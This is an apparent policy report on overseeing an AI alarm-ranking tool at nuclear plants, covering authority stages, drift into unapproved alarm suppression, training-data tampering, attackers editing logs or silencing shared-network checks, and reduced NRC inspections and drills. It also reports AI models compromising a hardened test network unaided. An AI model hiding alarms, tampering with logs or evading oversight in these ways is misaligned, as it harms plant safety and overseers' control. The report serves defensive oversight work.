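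During the advice step, the plant could test whether the tool improves operators' decisions by switching the ranking on for randomly chosen shifts and comparing the share of test intrusions operators catch with and without it. Detecting a small improvement, such as a rise in the catch rate from 90% to 95%, would take roughly 430 tests with the tool and 430 without, so several plants might have to pool their results.

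Suppressing alarms requires the most evidence because operators can't correct a decision they never see. The tool should pass 149 test alarms in a row, the standard used earlier for a filter, and the plant should keep reviewing a sample of the alarms the tool hides. At a US reactor, hiding alarms would break the current rule unless the NRC approved an alternative.

Reducing the tool's authority should be much easier than expanding it. Any shift supervisor should be able to return it from suppression to advice immediately, without first asking permission or justifying the decision.

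### How a tool crosses the line without a decision

A plant could end up suppressing alarms without ever approving it. Suppose the operators of a larger site, with 67 alarms a shift, open every alarm in the first month of the advice step. The 20 alarms the tool ranks highest nearly always include anything interesting, so by the sixth month the operators open only those and close the other 47 together. Nobody now assesses 70% of the alarms. An inspector who checked the tool's permissions would still find an advisory system, because the permissions haven't changed.

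Other changes can have the same effect. A software update might show only the first page of the list by default. A manager who sees how quickly the work gets done might remove one of two operators, leaving nobody with time to check the lower-ranked alarms. Baweja and colleagues warn of "function creep", the gradual extension of a system beyond its approved purpose. They mean mainly the misuse of personal data, but the term also fits these changes.

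A plant can detect this drift by measuring what operators do. It should log what share of low-ranked alarms they open, how long they spend on each, and how often they disagree with the tool. The plant could decide in advance that if operators open fewer than 95% of the low-ranked alarms in a month, it will treat the tool as suppressing alarms. It would then have to restore the checks or apply for the approval that suppression needs. The approval to use the tool for advice should also specify a minimum number of operators, so that cutting a post requires a new decision.

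### What IAEA computer security guidance requires

Hewes suggested in 2023 that IAEA computer security guidance could help facilities decide which processes to automate and which should keep human oversight. The main guide is the IAEA's *Computer Security for Nuclear Security*, published in 2021 as number 42-G in the agency's Nuclear Security Series. An organisation following it identifies the functions that support security and safety, then the computers those functions depend on, and then the worst that could happen if someone compromised each computer. This analysis ignores computer security measures already in place. Computers whose compromise could cause harm are called "sensitive digital assets", and the greater the harm, the stronger their protection should be.

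Under the guide, an organisation should usually give unassessed equipment very stringent protection and consider banning it. Laptops and test equipment that connect to a sensitive system only occasionally also need an assessment. By the same reasoning, so does the computer a supplier uses to retrain an alarm filter.

A more technical guide, the IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (17-T, revised in 2021), deals with individual plants. It uses computer security levels, which set how much protection a function needs, and zones, which group systems that need similar protection behind a shared boundary. The alarm system and office email would be in different zones, with controls on anything that passes between them.

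Under this approach, the alarm-ranking tool's protection should change with its role. During the trial, an attacker who took over the tool couldn't hide a live alarm, but its records would still be sensitive because they might show where the plant's detection is weak. Once the tool suppresses alarms, it needs at least as much protection as the alarm system itself. If the plant left it in its old zone, a weakly protected computer would control which alarms the operators see.

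The guidance says much less about human checks on automated decisions. 42-G calls for expert judgement in deciding which systems are sensitive and how much protection they need. It has chapters on responsibilities, risk assessment, training and exercises, but none on which decisions a person must make or approve. Hewes was therefore half right, because the guidance can help a plant work out how much harm a compromised system could do, but it doesn't say whether a person should approve, supervise or audit that system's decisions.

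In April 2025, the IAEA approved a coordinated research project on the computer security of AI in nuclear facilities and invited proposals. According to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*, the project will develop ways to find and protect against vulnerabilities, and AI-based tools for assessing security. VCDNP reports that participants in a discussion of AI regulation at the agency's computer security conference in May 2026 stressed the importance of such projects. Operators who are buying AI now will have to do so without the project's results.

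### Models and data from outside

Few plants will build an AI system from scratch. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that many systems contain data, software and hardware from external or open sources, and that an attacker may be able to use a system's training data to target it. Someone who tampered with the training images for an alarm filter could affect its decisions years later without entering the plant.

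A plant can partly protect itself by checking a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. A match with the supplier's fingerprint shows that the plant has the file the supplier meant to send, but not that the training data were sound. To check that, the plant needs records of where the data came from and its own tests with images the supplier has never seen. Those tests may still miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, which is another reason to use the second method.

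Cloud services make it harder to keep human oversight in place because the plant doesn't control the computers. The IAEA's 42-G calls for strict contract terms on matters such as access, data separation and data deletion. It also says that outsourcing a sensitive system doesn't remove the operator's responsibility for protecting it. An operator should refuse any contract that lets the supplier update a model without notice, because an update could invalidate the plant's earlier testing.

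### When an attacker can reach every check

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

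US nuclear plants isolate their critical systems from the internet and other outside networks, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). An attacker would need another way in, such as an infected maintenance laptop or an insider.

Once inside, the attacker could defeat several checks at once if they share a network. Suppose a filter misses 2% of intruders and a separate radar misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both miss 0.2%. But if both send their alarms over the same network, an attacker who controls it can silence them together. Let q be the share of intrusions in which that happens:

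P(both fail) = q + (1 − q) × 0.002

If q is only 1%, the two systems fail together about 1.2% of the time, six times as often as before. Improving the filter would barely change that figure, but giving the radar its own line to the alarm station could reverse most of the increase.

The log and the means of stopping the AI need the same separation. An intruder who can edit the log can hide what the filter did, and an off switch that exists only on a screen may not work when the operator needs it. A physical switch that sends sensor signals around the filter is safer because an attacker can't operate it from a keyboard.

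The regulators' 2024 paper explicitly leaves out the risk of attackers using AI to break into nuclear facilities. Its advice to isolate systems is still sound, but plants should now test that isolation against attackers equipped with current AI models.

### Fewer inspection hours

A plant can neglect any of these checks, so someone from outside has to inspect them. In early April 2026 the NRC approved a new security inspection programme for US power reactors that would use "about half the resources previously needed", according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC staff's proposal, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), would cut inspection from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

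That comparison sets the old programme's normal hours against the new one's minimum hours. The old programme's minimum hours, from the same staff paper, add up to 216, so the reduction from minimum to minimum is between 21% and 31%. Inspectors have been working to the old minimum since mid-2025, so the reduction from recent practice is substantial but less than half.

The new programme replaces eight of the 11 inspection procedures with two broader ones. NRC staff argue that the old procedures concentrated on compliance with separate requirements, while the new ones let inspectors watch the activities that matter most. This could help inspectors oversee the use of AI, because an inspector in the alarm station would see operators closing 47 alarms together, which someone checking the tool's permissions would miss.

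NRC staff concede that some areas may no longer get inspections at regular intervals. Inspectors used to review changes to security plans under a separate annual procedure, but these changes are now one of several topics from which they choose samples. A plant that moved its tool from advice to suppression might record that step as a change to its security plan, so inspectors could miss it. The NRC could address this by always sampling changes that give software a larger role.

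Computer security inspections will take place every three years instead of every two, reducing the annual number from 27 to 19. If a weakness appears at a random time, the average wait for the next inspection rises from 12 months to 18. The staff say plants now comply better, and the Inspector General judged the inspection programme robust and adaptive but its guidance unclear. Computer security still accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Nearly all of the 61 were of very low significance. Even so, computer security looks like the wrong area to inspect less often, because an attacker who reaches a plant's computers may be able to defeat several checks at once.

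### Who runs the attack drills

US law requires the NRC to test each plant's security with a mock attack at least once every three years. A team of pretend attackers tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, while the plant's guards try to stop them with simulated weapons. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these drills, one or two at a fuel facility. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

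These drills matter for automation because they test the sensors, the filter, the operator and the guards against people who are trying to beat them, which a test of the filter alone cannot do.

The NRC will keep running drills until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. After that, it will observe a single drill run by the plant's operator, according to the NRC's decision memo, *Staff Requirements* (2026). Staff must present a plan for the handover by June 2028. During the current cycle, operators can write the scenarios, but the NRC chooses the targets and routes of attack and must approve the scenarios.

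In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), senior NRC official Jeremy Groom said that operators know their facilities better than the NRC does, so their involvement will make the drills more realistic. The NRC will also stop labelling drills effective or ineffective, and Groom expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won. Staff add that time-outs and other artificial features of a drill can distort its outcome.

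In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman objects that the drills will become stage-managed events like professional wrestling. Lyman also argues that drills run by plant managers violate the NRC's legal duty to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Groom says the NRC will still pick the target, which would answer part of the objection. But the memo doesn't guarantee this after 2028, and it describes an expected move away from attackers provided by the NRC, which could leave a plant responsible for both sides of the drill.

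The conflict of interest would be greater at a plant with an AI filter. Its managers would know from their own tests which conditions the filter handles badly, and they would have a strong incentive to avoid them by holding the drill on a clear night. Drills already leave bad weather partly untested, since the NRC cancelled two in 2025 because of it. Operators could reasonably take over the logistics, but the NRC should keep choosing the date, the target and the attackers.

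A single drill is also weak evidence of how well a plant is defended. A plant that would lose one drill in five still has an 80% chance of winning one drill and a 64% chance of winning two in a row. Staff recommended two drills per inspection, partly because one may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack, but the commission kept the number at one. It told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly. But dropping the labels will end the annual count of ineffective drills, one of the few public signs of a decline.
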